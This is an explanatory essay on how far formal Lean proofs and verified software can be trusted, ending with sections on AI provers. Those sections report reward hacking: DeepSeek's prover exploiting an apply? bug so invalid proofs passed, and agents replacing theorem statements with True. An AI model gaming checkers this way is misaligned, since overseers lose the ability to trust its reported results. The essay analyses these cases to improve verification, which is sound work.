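On 23 November Alpöge admitted that he had been joking when he described a written proof of 250,000 pages. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter Lean versions they had produced with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for a version meant for people to read and 76,000 for a compact one. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version on 26 November and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also went well.

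A new proof needs a new check, but the statement doesn't need another review if it is kept in a separate file and the new proof is compared with that same file. Nobody has to read the 17 million lines or the 76,000 lines to know what Alpöge proved.

Understanding why the hypothesis is true will take longer. Rubinstein is writing an explanation with the help of several AI models. The 22 November version has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. An error in it wouldn't affect the Lean proof, for the same reason that the Lean check didn't show every step of OpenAI's paper to be correct.

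In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era." According to Business Standard, the rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was excited that somebody had solved the problem, but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

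### How can people review a formal statement?

The simplest method is to put a short statement in a separate challenge file, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did. In a list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics, most entries take a line or two of Lean, with a comment in plain English. One entry states that all zeros of the zeta function are simple, and its comment explains that mathematicians usually mean only the zeros other than the negative even numbers, since those are classically known to be simple.

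A short file can still depend on long definitions, and a file for the Navier–Stokes problem has to include many of them itself. Reviewers also need to know both Lean and the subject. Rute recommends that they inspect the full term as well as the text, because the term would reveal a redefined plus sign.

Lean can also introduce mistakes when it reads a file. By default, it can treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so a misspelt name may silently become an extra parameter of the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off for benchmark problems, so that Lean reports the misspelling as an error.

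Test lemmas are small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. For example, one could test a definition of "prime" by proving that 7 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not. For a theorem with many hypotheses, the most useful test is to construct an example that satisfies all of them. Trying to construct one would have exposed the mistake about shortest periods, because no example exists. People can also try to prove the statement's negation, or use a learned prover to try.

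Test lemmas rarely settle the matter. A definition of "prime" that mistakenly includes 91 would pass all three tests above. The zeta function is unusual because two general theorems determine it almost completely. Sutherland used another kind of test for the Riemann hypothesis, checking whether Alpöge's proof could also yield statements known to be equivalent to it. If the formal hypothesis had been too weak, some of these derivations should have failed.

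Two people can also formalize the same statement independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The proof can take real work even when both versions are correct. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet appeared, so the benchmark described one as a closed set that equals the set of its cluster points. A later version uses a definition that Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians switch between the two without thinking, but in Lean their equivalence has to be proved.

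If the two versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, and the failed proof often shows where. If they are equivalent, they may still share a mistake. Two translators can be misled by the same convention about subtraction, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same errors in separately written programs. Both translations can also be faithful to a source that is wrong. ProverBench's formula for x² + y² − 1 = 4xy has its variables swapped, so two careful translations of it would agree and both contain the swap.

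Who writes the statement also matters. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can make its task easier by changing the statement, even by accident. Loeffler and Stoll had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to fit into their definition, whereas OpenAI's statement came out together with its proof. That doesn't make the statement wrong, but somebody other than the model should compare it with Fefferman's text line by line.

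## What does a proof about a program say about the program that runs?

Even a carefully reviewed theorem about software describes a verified model, while people use the compiled program. The compression library lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, is a good example. kirancodes.me gives one of its main theorems, which looks like this with shorter names:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
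    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem implies that anyone who compresses less than a gigabyte of data and then decompresses it gets the original back without an error. `level` controls how much work `compress` does to save space. The theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. It doesn't cover files that `compress` did not produce or limit how long either function takes.

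### From the definition to the processor

In Lean's logic, a `ByteArray` is a list of bytes inside a couple of wrappers. A real list, which stores the address of the next byte with each one, would be slow and wasteful, so the running program keeps the bytes side by side in one block of memory. Hand-written C and C++ code manages this block. Anyone who applies the theorem to the running program assumes that this code always produces the same results as the list would.

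Lean's compiler strips out the proofs and translates what remains into C. By definition, changing one byte of an array produces a new array, but the compiled program saves work by overwriting the old one if nothing else refers to it. To check this, the program counts the references to each array while it runs. A wrong count could make it overwrite data that `compress` still needs.

A C compiler then produces machine code, and a linker joins it to Lean's runtime, a library that handles memory, large numbers and interaction with the operating system. The C compiler has to preserve the program's meaning. The program also needs enough memory, because the theorem assumes unlimited memory, while the real program stops if it runs out.

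The operating system loads the program, reads the user's file and saves the result. If the disk fills up and only half of the compressed file is saved, the theorem is still true, because `compress` returned the right bytes. The processor also has to carry out each instruction as its manual describes, and the memory has to keep the values written to it.

Unverified software depends on all of this too, so verification adds no new risk here. But people may take fewer precautions if they hear that a program has been proved correct.

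### Where Lean replaces one function with another

Lean programmers can also tell the compiler to run different code from the code they verified. Here are two ways to add up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)

def fastSum (n : Nat) : Nat := n * (n + 1) / 2
```

`sumTo` is easy to reason about but takes n steps. The programmer can use the `implemented_by` attribute to make the compiled program run `fastSum` whenever the source calls `sumTo`. Lean checks that the two functions have the same type, but doesn't require a proof that they agree. If the programmer had typed n − 1 instead of n + 1 in `fastSum`, every theorem about `sumTo` would still be true, but the program would print wrong sums.

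The `csimp` attribute requires a proof that the original function and its replacement are equal, so the replacement adds nothing to the trusted base beyond the compiler.

A third attribute, `extern`, replaces a function with one written in another language, usually C. Proving in Lean that the two functions agree would require first describing C in Lean's logic. Lean's own library uses `extern` for arithmetic, arrays and strings. Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem used a string function whose compiled version was faulty. The fault affected a theorem only because `native_decide` turned the compiled function's output into an axiom.

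Some foreign functions, such as the one that reads from a file, have no usable definition in Lean. Lean has only their types, so nobody can prove which bytes a read will return without adding an axiom about the function. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) shows how such axioms can go wrong in Rocq. In one example, an axiom states that a foreign function returns at least 3, but the function returns 0. Rocq then accepts a proof that a certain test always succeeds, and the compiled program reports that the test failed.

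Even without a false axiom, a foreign function can break the rules of the logic. In Rocq, a function always gives the same result for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé connect a Rocq name to a counter that goes up by one at each call. Rocq can then prove that two calls give the same result, even though each call in the running program gives a different one.

### Testing a verified library

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent test lean-zip by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Gopinathan first removed an optional link to the C library zlib, along with the theorems and documentation, which might have led the agent to give up early by revealing that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known flaws in zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found two bugs elsewhere but no memory errors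 in the C code that Lean generated from lean-zip.

One was a heap buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. The runtime needs 24 bytes of its own for every array, so it reserves 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. It did this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2^64 − 1:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which a 64-bit number stores as 23
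```

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and let the program read an almost unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by listing an enormous size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan updated the post.

The other bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which none of the proofs covered. The parser accepted any size it found in a ZIP file's header, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the size of the file.

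Gopinathan's title, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, annoyed some readers, who correctly replied that the tests hadn't broken any property proved in Lean. The theorem above covers only data smaller than a gigabyte, while the overflow requires an array of nearly 2^64 bytes, and fixing either bug doesn't change the proofs. But Gopinathan was responding to an announcement that, according to the post's summary, presented lean-zip as correct from end to end. Opening a hostile ZIP file runs the parser and the runtime as well as the verified functions, and an attacker can target any of them.

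The test is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it first appears. Claude's tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in code that nobody has proved anything about. The theorems are about getting the right data back, which a fuzzer checks only if somebody gives it the correct output to compare against.

### Random programs for C compilers

A better test of verified code requires a way to recognise wrong answers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) did this by comparing the output of different compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random C program and compiles it with several compilers. Each executable prints a checksum of the program's variables. If one checksum differs from the rest, the compiler that built that executable probably miscompiled the program.

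This works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero, after which a program may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, which leave the compiler a choice. The programs Csmith generates must not depend on any of them.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, the usual compiler on Linux, treated 1 as greater than 255.

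One of the 11 was CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler. The first expression it was known to compile wrongly was `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert 1.6 compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into the largest possible value, so the compiled code returned "false". Yang and colleagues found six bugs of this kind, all in the unverified front end, which prepares C code for the verified passes.

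Two more CompCert bugs came from an omission in its formal description of the PowerPC processor. The processor's instruction for reserving memory has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with the number 44,432, which is too large. The correctness proof was valid, but it assumed a processor without the limit. The assembler, the program that turns assembly language into machine code, rejected the instruction.

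Partly in response to the front-end bugs, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of C's implicit conversions between number types. Yang and colleagues then tested the new development version for about six years of processor time and never found it generating wrong code. CompCert was the only compiler tested that had no bugs in its optimisations. I think this is the best experimental evidence that verifying software works, although Csmith at the time didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory.

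Monniaux and Boulmé describe CompCert bugs found later. The verified part of CompCert outputs a data structure representing assembly code, which unverified OCaml code prints as text. The printer sometimes wrote the arguments of a rare multiplication instruction in the wrong order. The code for copying a block of memory was also unverified and could silently produce a wrong program on four types of processor.

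Other faults were in the formal descriptions of processors. Some of CompCert's instructions stand for short sequences of real ones, which may overwrite other registers (the processor's small storage slots). For several processors, the description omitted some of the registers that could be overwritten. This did no harm because CompCert never kept anything important in them. But somebody could have added an optimisation that stored important values there, proved it correct, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong programs.

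### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reading and testing three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which run on several servers at once so that a service survives if one fails. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, and three were in verification tools.

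Many shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, so if the network delivered a message twice, a server could replace new data with old. Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on the disk, and a crash at that moment lost data. A Verdi client could also insert extra commands by putting line breaks into a request.

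One crash occurred in code that Rocq generated from a verified Verdi function. The function lists the log entries that a server missed while it was away. It calls itself once per entry, and each call uses part of the stack, a limited area of memory. After more than 500,000 missed requests, the stack was full and the server crashed. The function returns the right list for a log of any length only if the machine has unlimited memory.

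One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the modified code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never intended the specification to cover this.

A worse fault was in IronFleet's build tool, which looked for one message from the verifier and ignored a later message that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the tool reported success, even for a program that asserted `False`. The effect was like that of a soundness bug, although the prover's logic was fine.

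None of the 16 bugs in the verified systems was in the protocols the servers use to agree with one another, although Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs there. These protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do more and have far more users.

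The faulty connecting code was usually a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted base, so ordinary tests can focus on it. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What do the compiler theorems cover?

The alternative to testing the unverified parts is to prove more of them correct. The manual for CompCert states its main theorem roughly as follows:

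*If the compiler turns source program S into code C without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of C improves on one of the behaviours that the language allows for S.*

"Observable behaviour" includes input, output and whether the program finishes, but not running time or memory use. "Improves" allows for source programs that go wrong. If S divides by zero, C must behave like S up to that point and may then do anything. So the theorem doesn't protect against mistakes in the source, but a proof that every behaviour of S is safe also applies to C.

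CompCert's theorem covers 15 passes, from the syntax tree of the C program to a syntax tree for assembly language. According to the manual, this is about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms. The proof doesn't cover the assembler and linker. CompCert runs as OCaml code that Rocq generates from CompCert's definitions, so users also have to trust Rocq's code generator and the OCaml compiler. *Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a verified compiler that could remove the need to trust them for programs written in a subset of Rocq's language.

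The theorem for CakeML, the compiler on which the verified checker Candle depends, extends further in both directions, from reading the source text and checking its types to the bytes of machine code. The program's memory management and its arithmetic with large numbers are also verified. The proof still assumes that a small amount of C code for input and output behaves as described. CakeML's formal descriptions of processors can also be wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé mention that its MIPS-64 version had a problem with oversized numbers much like CompCert's on the PowerPC.

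In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Andreas Lööw and colleagues extended CakeML's theorem to the hardware design. They built a processor called Silver and proved that its circuit description follows the instruction set that the compiler assumes. Their proof doesn't cover the tools that turn the description into a physical circuit, or the circuit itself. Silver is much simpler than the processor in a phone.

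### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Its developers proved in Isabelle/HOL that about 10,000 lines of C follow a specification, and that under this specification one program can't change another's data without permission. When they published *seL4*, they still assumed that the C compiler was correct.

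For some processors, seL4's developers no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct. They compile the kernel with GCC, then use automatic tools to prove that the resulting machine code behaves as the C code specifies. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, explained that using the verified compiler CompCert instead would have left a gap, because its proof uses a different logic and nobody could be certain that its description of C matched theirs. Checking only the compiled kernel also means they don't have to prove anything about other programs. But the solvers that do most of the proving provide less assurance than Isabelle.

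seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel must be correct. The code that manages the processor's caches must not affect what the kernel computes. Devices such as network cards, which can write to memory without going through the processor, must not overwrite the kernel.

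Virtual memory, the mechanism by which a processor gives each program its own view of memory, can also affect how the kernel reads its own data. The developers worked out conditions that prevent this from causing problems and proved that the kernel meets them. But Isabelle doesn't check that the list of conditions is complete, and the developers write that "you have to trust us" on this.

The proof that secrets don't leak from one program to another relies on an extra assumption that the developers know is false. The proof covers every channel of information in the model, but the model has no clock, so a program may still learn something about another program from how long its own operations take.

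| Project | The proof starts from | The proof extends to | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Theorems about compression and decompression | Definitions in Lean | Archive parser, compilers, runtime |
| CompCert | Syntax tree of a C program | Assembly code as a data structure | Parts of the front end, assembler, linker |
| CakeML | Source text | Machine code | C code for input and output |
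| seL4 | Specification and security properties | C code, or machine code on some processors | Boot code, assembly code, caches, timing |

According to seL4's account of its proofs, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the first proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, small defects appeared in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. The developers are reporting on their own work, and they don't count cases where the code follows a specification that somebody dislikes. Even so, the code has been in use for more than 15 years, much longer than any of the other tests in this section lasted.

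### Compilers written by AI agents

Verifying software used to take years of expert work. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that OpenAI, Anthropic, and start-ups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence hope to do it with AI and Lean. Somebody still has to write the specification, and the designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use the program.

In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote Axon, a compiler for a small programming language, in 34 days under his supervision. The agent also produced the proofs and the formal description of the processor. Rinard didn't read the verified code. Some optimisations change often, so he had each of these produce a certificate that the new code is equivalent to the old, instead of verifying the optimisation itself. A verified checker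 examines the certificate, and the compiler discards the optimisation if the check fails.

Ordinary testing found a bug in Axon that the proofs could easily have missed. The compiler was storing values in register x18, which ARM processors allow but macOS reserves. Axon's formal description covers the hardware but not the operating system, so a program that uses x18 can fail on a Mac even though it is correct in the model. Rinard had the agent add a check that bans this register and two others.

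Six months later, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a translation of CompCert's verified core, 149,038 lines of Rocq code, into Lean. One expert directed many AI agents in parallel, and the main work took about six weeks. In the first draft, the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which Lean accepted because `True` is a valid theorem. A review found these replacements before the agents began most of the proofs.

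The final Lean version has a proof of the same kind of theorem as the original, for one type of processor, with no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. No theorem connects the Lean and Rocq versions, but Wang and colleagues tested them and found that they produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs at the higher optimisation level.

After the move to Lean, users of the verified core have to trust Lean's compiler, its runtime and an ordinary C compiler instead of Rocq's code generator and the OCaml compiler. The programmers used faster replacements for some definitions, but only through `csimp`, with a proof that each equals the original. The unverified front end is still in OCaml, so the port also needs new, unverified code to pass programs between the two languages.

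Verifying a C compiler written in Lean does not verify Lean's own compiler. In principle, CompCert could compile the C code that Lean's compiler produces, but errors could remain in the translation from Lean to C and in the runtime, which is partly written in C++. As far as I know, nobody has yet verified the path from Lean to machine code for programs such as lean-zip.

### Faults below the model

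All these theorems assume that memory keeps its contents. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel showed that an attacker can exploit a memory error. They wrote a Java program that obeyed all of Java's safety rules and filled the memory with carefully arranged data, then heated the memory chips with a lamp until a bit changed. A single wrong bit let the program take control of the Java system about 70 per cent of the time. They pointed out that the same attack would work against proof-carrying code, because the safety proof assumes that bits don't change.

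An attacker can also cause memory errors using only software. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in the next, an effect known as Rowhammer. Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced errors this way in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested (*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, 2014). A year later, researchers at Google used the effect to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program. On such a chip, a program running under seL4 could change another program's data without the kernel's permission.

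Speculative execution is different because the processor does what its designers intended. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. If the length of the array is slow to arrive from memory, the processor predicts that the check will succeed and does the read before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result. But the read has already changed which data are in the cache, and another program can detect this by timing its own reads. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, uses this to reveal secret data from outside the array.

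A proof that the program never reads outside its array remains valid, because in the model instructions run one after another and discarded reads don't exist. Later models include these reads. *Spectector* (Marco Guarnieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that uses such a model to prove that a program doesn't leak data through them, or to find the leak. The model covers wrong guesses about which branch a program will take. Processors also guess about other things, such as whether a read depends on an earlier unfinished write, and a proof in this model doesn't cover leaks from those guesses.

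## What changes when a trained model writes the proofs?

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it. A kernel gives the same result for a proof term whether a mathematician wrote it or a program generated it at random. On this view, nobody needs to trust a learned prover, because people check its proofs.

It doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof if the checker never accepts an invalid proof and the statement is the right one. If the checker has bugs, the author matters, because the author determines which proofs the checker receives. Human users run into these bugs by accident, if at all. A learned prover rewarded for each accepted proof searches for anything the checker accepts, and it earns the same reward for exploiting a bug as for a valid proof.

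### How training finds the faults

Many learned provers are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek does this. In each round, the model writes 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. A proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares the candidates for the same problem and reinforces those that scored better than the rest.

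Suppose 31 candidate proofs fail and one invalid proof passes because of a fault in the checker. The average reward is 1/32, so the invalid proof's reward of 1 is far above average, and the model becomes more likely to write something similar. If 16 of the other candidates had been genuine proofs, the average would be 17/32, and the invalid proof's reward would exceed it by only about half as much. So this kind of training reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the model can't otherwise solve.

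This is usually called reward hacking. Rute pointed out that a model can do it without a devious plan, by trying millions of things at random, coming across a bug, and learning to repeat whatever worked. A person who comes across the same bug will often notice that the theorem was suspiciously easy to prove, and has little reason to use the trick again.

In the same way, a prover tends to prove the faulty statements in a list. Suppose three of 300 open problems are trivial only because they were misstated in Lean, and the prover can solve one of the others. It will return four accepted proofs, three of which don't solve the intended problems.

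Austin Hatfield ran the language model Gemini 3 Flash on 297 formal conjectures listed as unsolved. His checks banned 19 words, such as `sorry`, and inspected the axioms. The model solved one conjecture, apparently from a list of problems by the mathematician Ben Green, in 178 seconds. Hatfield announced the result on the Lean forum in *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026). Less than two hours later, Paul Lezeau replied that the Lean statement was only a trivial bound, already in the literature, and had been wrongly labeled as open. A second kernel wouldn't have helped, because nothing suggests that the proof was invalid.

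### How often is an accepted proof invalid?

Let a be the probability that an attempt is a genuine proof, and b the probability that it is invalid but the checker accepts it anyway. The checker rejects all other attempts. The chance that an accepted proof is invalid is then b/(a + b). The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

| Situation | a | b | Chance that an accepted proof is invalid |
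|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.9 | 0.0001 | About 0.01% |
| Hard problems | 0.001 | 0.0001 | About 9% |
| Hard problems, after training has reinforced an exploit | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| A false statement | 0 | Anything above 0 | 100% |

The checker accepts equally few invalid proofs in the first two rows, but valid proofs are rare on hard problems, so invalid ones make up a larger share of what it accepts. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence for open problems, where people most want that evidence.

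Developers usually let a prover try many times and keep a proof that passes. If the attempts are independent, this doesn't change the chance that the first accepted proof is invalid, but it makes a false acceptance more likely. If b = 0.0001, a single attempt to prove a false statement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. With 1,024 attempts, the most that Ren and colleagues allowed on one set of competition problems, the chance that at least one passes is about 10 per cent.

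Extra checks lower b. A second kernel that catches nine out of ten false acceptances would bring the 50 per cent in the third row back down to 9 per cent. It helps if the prover has never trained against that kernel and so hasn't learned its faults.

### What DeepSeek's prover learned

In 2025, Lean users discovered that DeepSeek's prover had learned an exploit that the company's paper had presented as a success. DeepSeek had trained a small version with 7 billion parameters and a large one with 671 billion. The small one solved 13 problems that the large one had not, all from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. Ren and colleagues noted, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number.

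The forum discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) began on 30 April. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. The `apply?` tactic searches the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal. If none finishes the proof, it leaves a gap, as `sorry` does.

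Lean should have warned about the gap, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a gap left by `apply?` could suppress later warnings and error messages. `Cardinal.toNat` left a universe level undetermined, an error that made Lean discard the theorem without sending it to the kernel. Lean reported neither the gap nor the error. DeepSeek's checking program apparently looked only at Lean's messages, so it counted the theorem as proved.

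The kernel accepted nothing, so this wasn't a soundness bug. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that might have caught it. Replaying the compiled file with lean4checker would not have been enough, since the file contained no theorem to replay. `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem by giving an error that the theorem didn't exist. SafeVerify, which checks that each theorem in a reference file is also in the submission, reported one as "not found in submission".

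While investigating, Thomas Zhu found a second fault, in Lean 4.19.0, that made `#print axioms` report no axioms for a theorem with a gap. Rute at first thought the model had exploited this fault too, but later called his own posts too sensationalist. Forum users found that the fault the model did exploit was present only in versions up to 4.12.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it was fixed in 4.20.0, perhaps because they confused the two faults.

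Few of DeepSeek's main results depended on the exploit, including only one of the 439 proofs it had released for the miniF2F benchmark. George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the large model's 49 PutnamBench proofs with SafeVerify, and all of them passed. But he found that mistakes in two of the statements made them much too easy to prove, which reduced the score to 47.

DeepSeek later revised its paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems. The revision also describes how a model exploited contradictory hypotheses in a CombiBench problem. According to DeepSeek, the `Cardinal.toNat` trick did not appear in the large model's output.

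SafeVerify's maintainer, GasStationManager, suspected that the large model had nevertheless written the invalid miniF2F proof, because DeepSeek had removed the file and lowered that model's score by one. The results in the original paper make the small model a likelier source. In that half of miniF2F, 220 of the 222 solutions came from an earlier stage of training, in which a small prover filled in steps that a general language model had sketched. The large model added the other two, both in a different category. If the invalid proof came from the earlier stage, it may have become training data, since DeepSeek trained its models on proofs that Lean had accepted.

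### Can language models spot such proofs?

GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, gave the invalid miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two language models that had no access to Lean for the test. Both identified the `apply?` line as a problem. But both rejected a valid proof because they couldn't determine what its automated tactics did.

GasStationManager then asked them to check only the intermediate claims, and reported that they found these correct. But one of the claims is false. It looks like the inequality between the average of m non-negative numbers and the m-th root of their product. The root is written as the power 1/m, though, and Zhu had noticed that Lean treats this as whole-number division. For m = 2 the exponent is therefore 0 and the right-hand side is 1, so the claim says that any two non-negative numbers have an average of at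 least 1. This is false when both numbers are 0. Since no genuine proof could fill this gap, only an exploit could have got past the checker.

A model that reads proofs can still help decide what people should look at. But it may misread things in the same way as the model that wrote them, especially if the same company trained both.

### What training pipelines changed

The simplest response was to forbid the `apply?` tactic. *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for proof search, now blocks it by default, which stops the known exploit but not new ones.

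GasStationManager urged laboratories to use the safest possible checker during training, because having to repair a prover after using the computing time is worse. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend the strictest available checks for rewards. Strict checks are slower, though, and Chris Bailey, who wrote the checker nanoda, doubted that replaying everything a proof depends on would be practical inside a training loop. As a compromise, Rute proposed training with a fast checker and using a slower, stricter one on occasional samples and on every result a laboratory publishes.

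GasStationManager also suggested planting "canaries", statements that the trainers know to be false. Any accepted proof of a canary reveals a fault. In a variant, trainers plant both a statement and its negation and see whether the checker accepts proofs of both. Rute objected that a model may not attempt an obviously false statement, though it might attempt a less obvious one. GasStationManager warned that if trainers discard every version of a model that exploits the checker to prove a canary, they may end up with a version that exploits it only on other statements.

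More recent work separates the ways a score can mislead. *ProofGate* counts a proof only if it passes four checks, which cover its axioms, forbidden tactics, possible counterexamples to the statement, and how well the statement matches the original problem. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) presents a search method that scores attempted proofs with Kimina Lean Server, which had reported one of DeepSeek's sample proofs as incomplete. The paper's subtitle still calls for kernel-level auditing of proofs.

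It is harder to find out what the companies changed. DeepSeek corrected its paper and its published proofs, but it doesn't seem to have released its training code, so outsiders can't check whether the reward still depends on Lean's messages.

### Exploits that nobody asked for

Most of the false Lean proofs of 2026 came from people looking for bugs. Tristan Stérin, Patrick Hulin and Trail of Bits each directed models to look for bugs or used models to help with the search. Such searches show what a model can find when asked, but not how often it would exploit a bug unprompted.

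DeepSeek's prover is the clearest case of a model taking a shortcut unprompted, and it needed only ordinary tactics. The agents that translated CompCert into Lean also took a shortcut, replacing theorem statements with `True`, though they did this while working on the translation, not during training. Neither case involved a kernel bug.

The public record is unclear on some other cases. Outsiders don't know how much of the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture Ramana Kumar asked for. OpenAI reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, some of which could have first turned up as reward hacking in training. In February 2026 Adomas Baliuka wrote in Hatfield's thread that he knew of no language model that used Lean hacks to cheat on benchmarks. DeepSeek's revised paper was already public, so his remark is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

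### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two people who work on formal methods made a public bet of $256 about whether Lean's users would be fooled. One has a background in applied security. The other writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. The security specialist wins if, within a year of the bet's publication, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

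- it attracts discussion on the Lean forum, for example because it claims to settle a significant problem;
- at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it there;
- it passes Comparator;
- it is flawed, because of a subtle mistake in the statement or because it exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, in a broad sense;
- people need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

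The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Both bettors expect more soundness bugs and more models that cheat. They disagree about how long a false proof would stay accepted once experts looked at it.

The security specialist argues that companies are under great commercial pressure to train models on tasks that a program can grade, and that theorem proving is the best such task. He says reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He also cites attacks such as Rowhammer, which broke assumptions that programmers hadn't thought to question. He concedes that reviewers could tell the Collatz disproof was cheating, but he expects later ones to be better disguised.

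The metaprogrammer relies on the export file, which Comparator checks and which can't run code. Investigators can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it in many ways, and an exploit that the kernel wrongly accepts will probably look odd in at least one of them. For example, they can print each definition as ordinary source code and have Lean read it back. The malformed definition in the Collatz disproof fails this test. A proof that changes how Lean reads a file also needs distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. His main worry is volume, because models can easily produce 100 million lines of code in which to hide something.

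A proof can be too long for people to read, but a program can inspect 100 million lines as well as 100. This favours the metaprogrammer when the flaw is an exploit. But each inspection finds only the kind of oddity that somebody thought to look for, and none of them helps if the statement is wrong, because the export then looks normal. He admits that he gave little thought to mistakes in the trusted statement, and I think they are the most likely way for him to lose.

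The terms are also an imperfect measure of what the two want to know. They agreed that a win for the security specialist would indicate serious misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. But the specialist could also win because of an innocent mistake in a statement, and the metaprogrammer would win if a false proof went undetected until the bet expired.

No proof seems to have met the conditions by early December 2026. Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem wouldn't count, since Comparator rejects its extra axiom under the usual settings. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind the bet is about, and it passed Comparator, but nobody has found a flaw in it. If somebody found one before the bet expires, the 48 hours would long since have passed.

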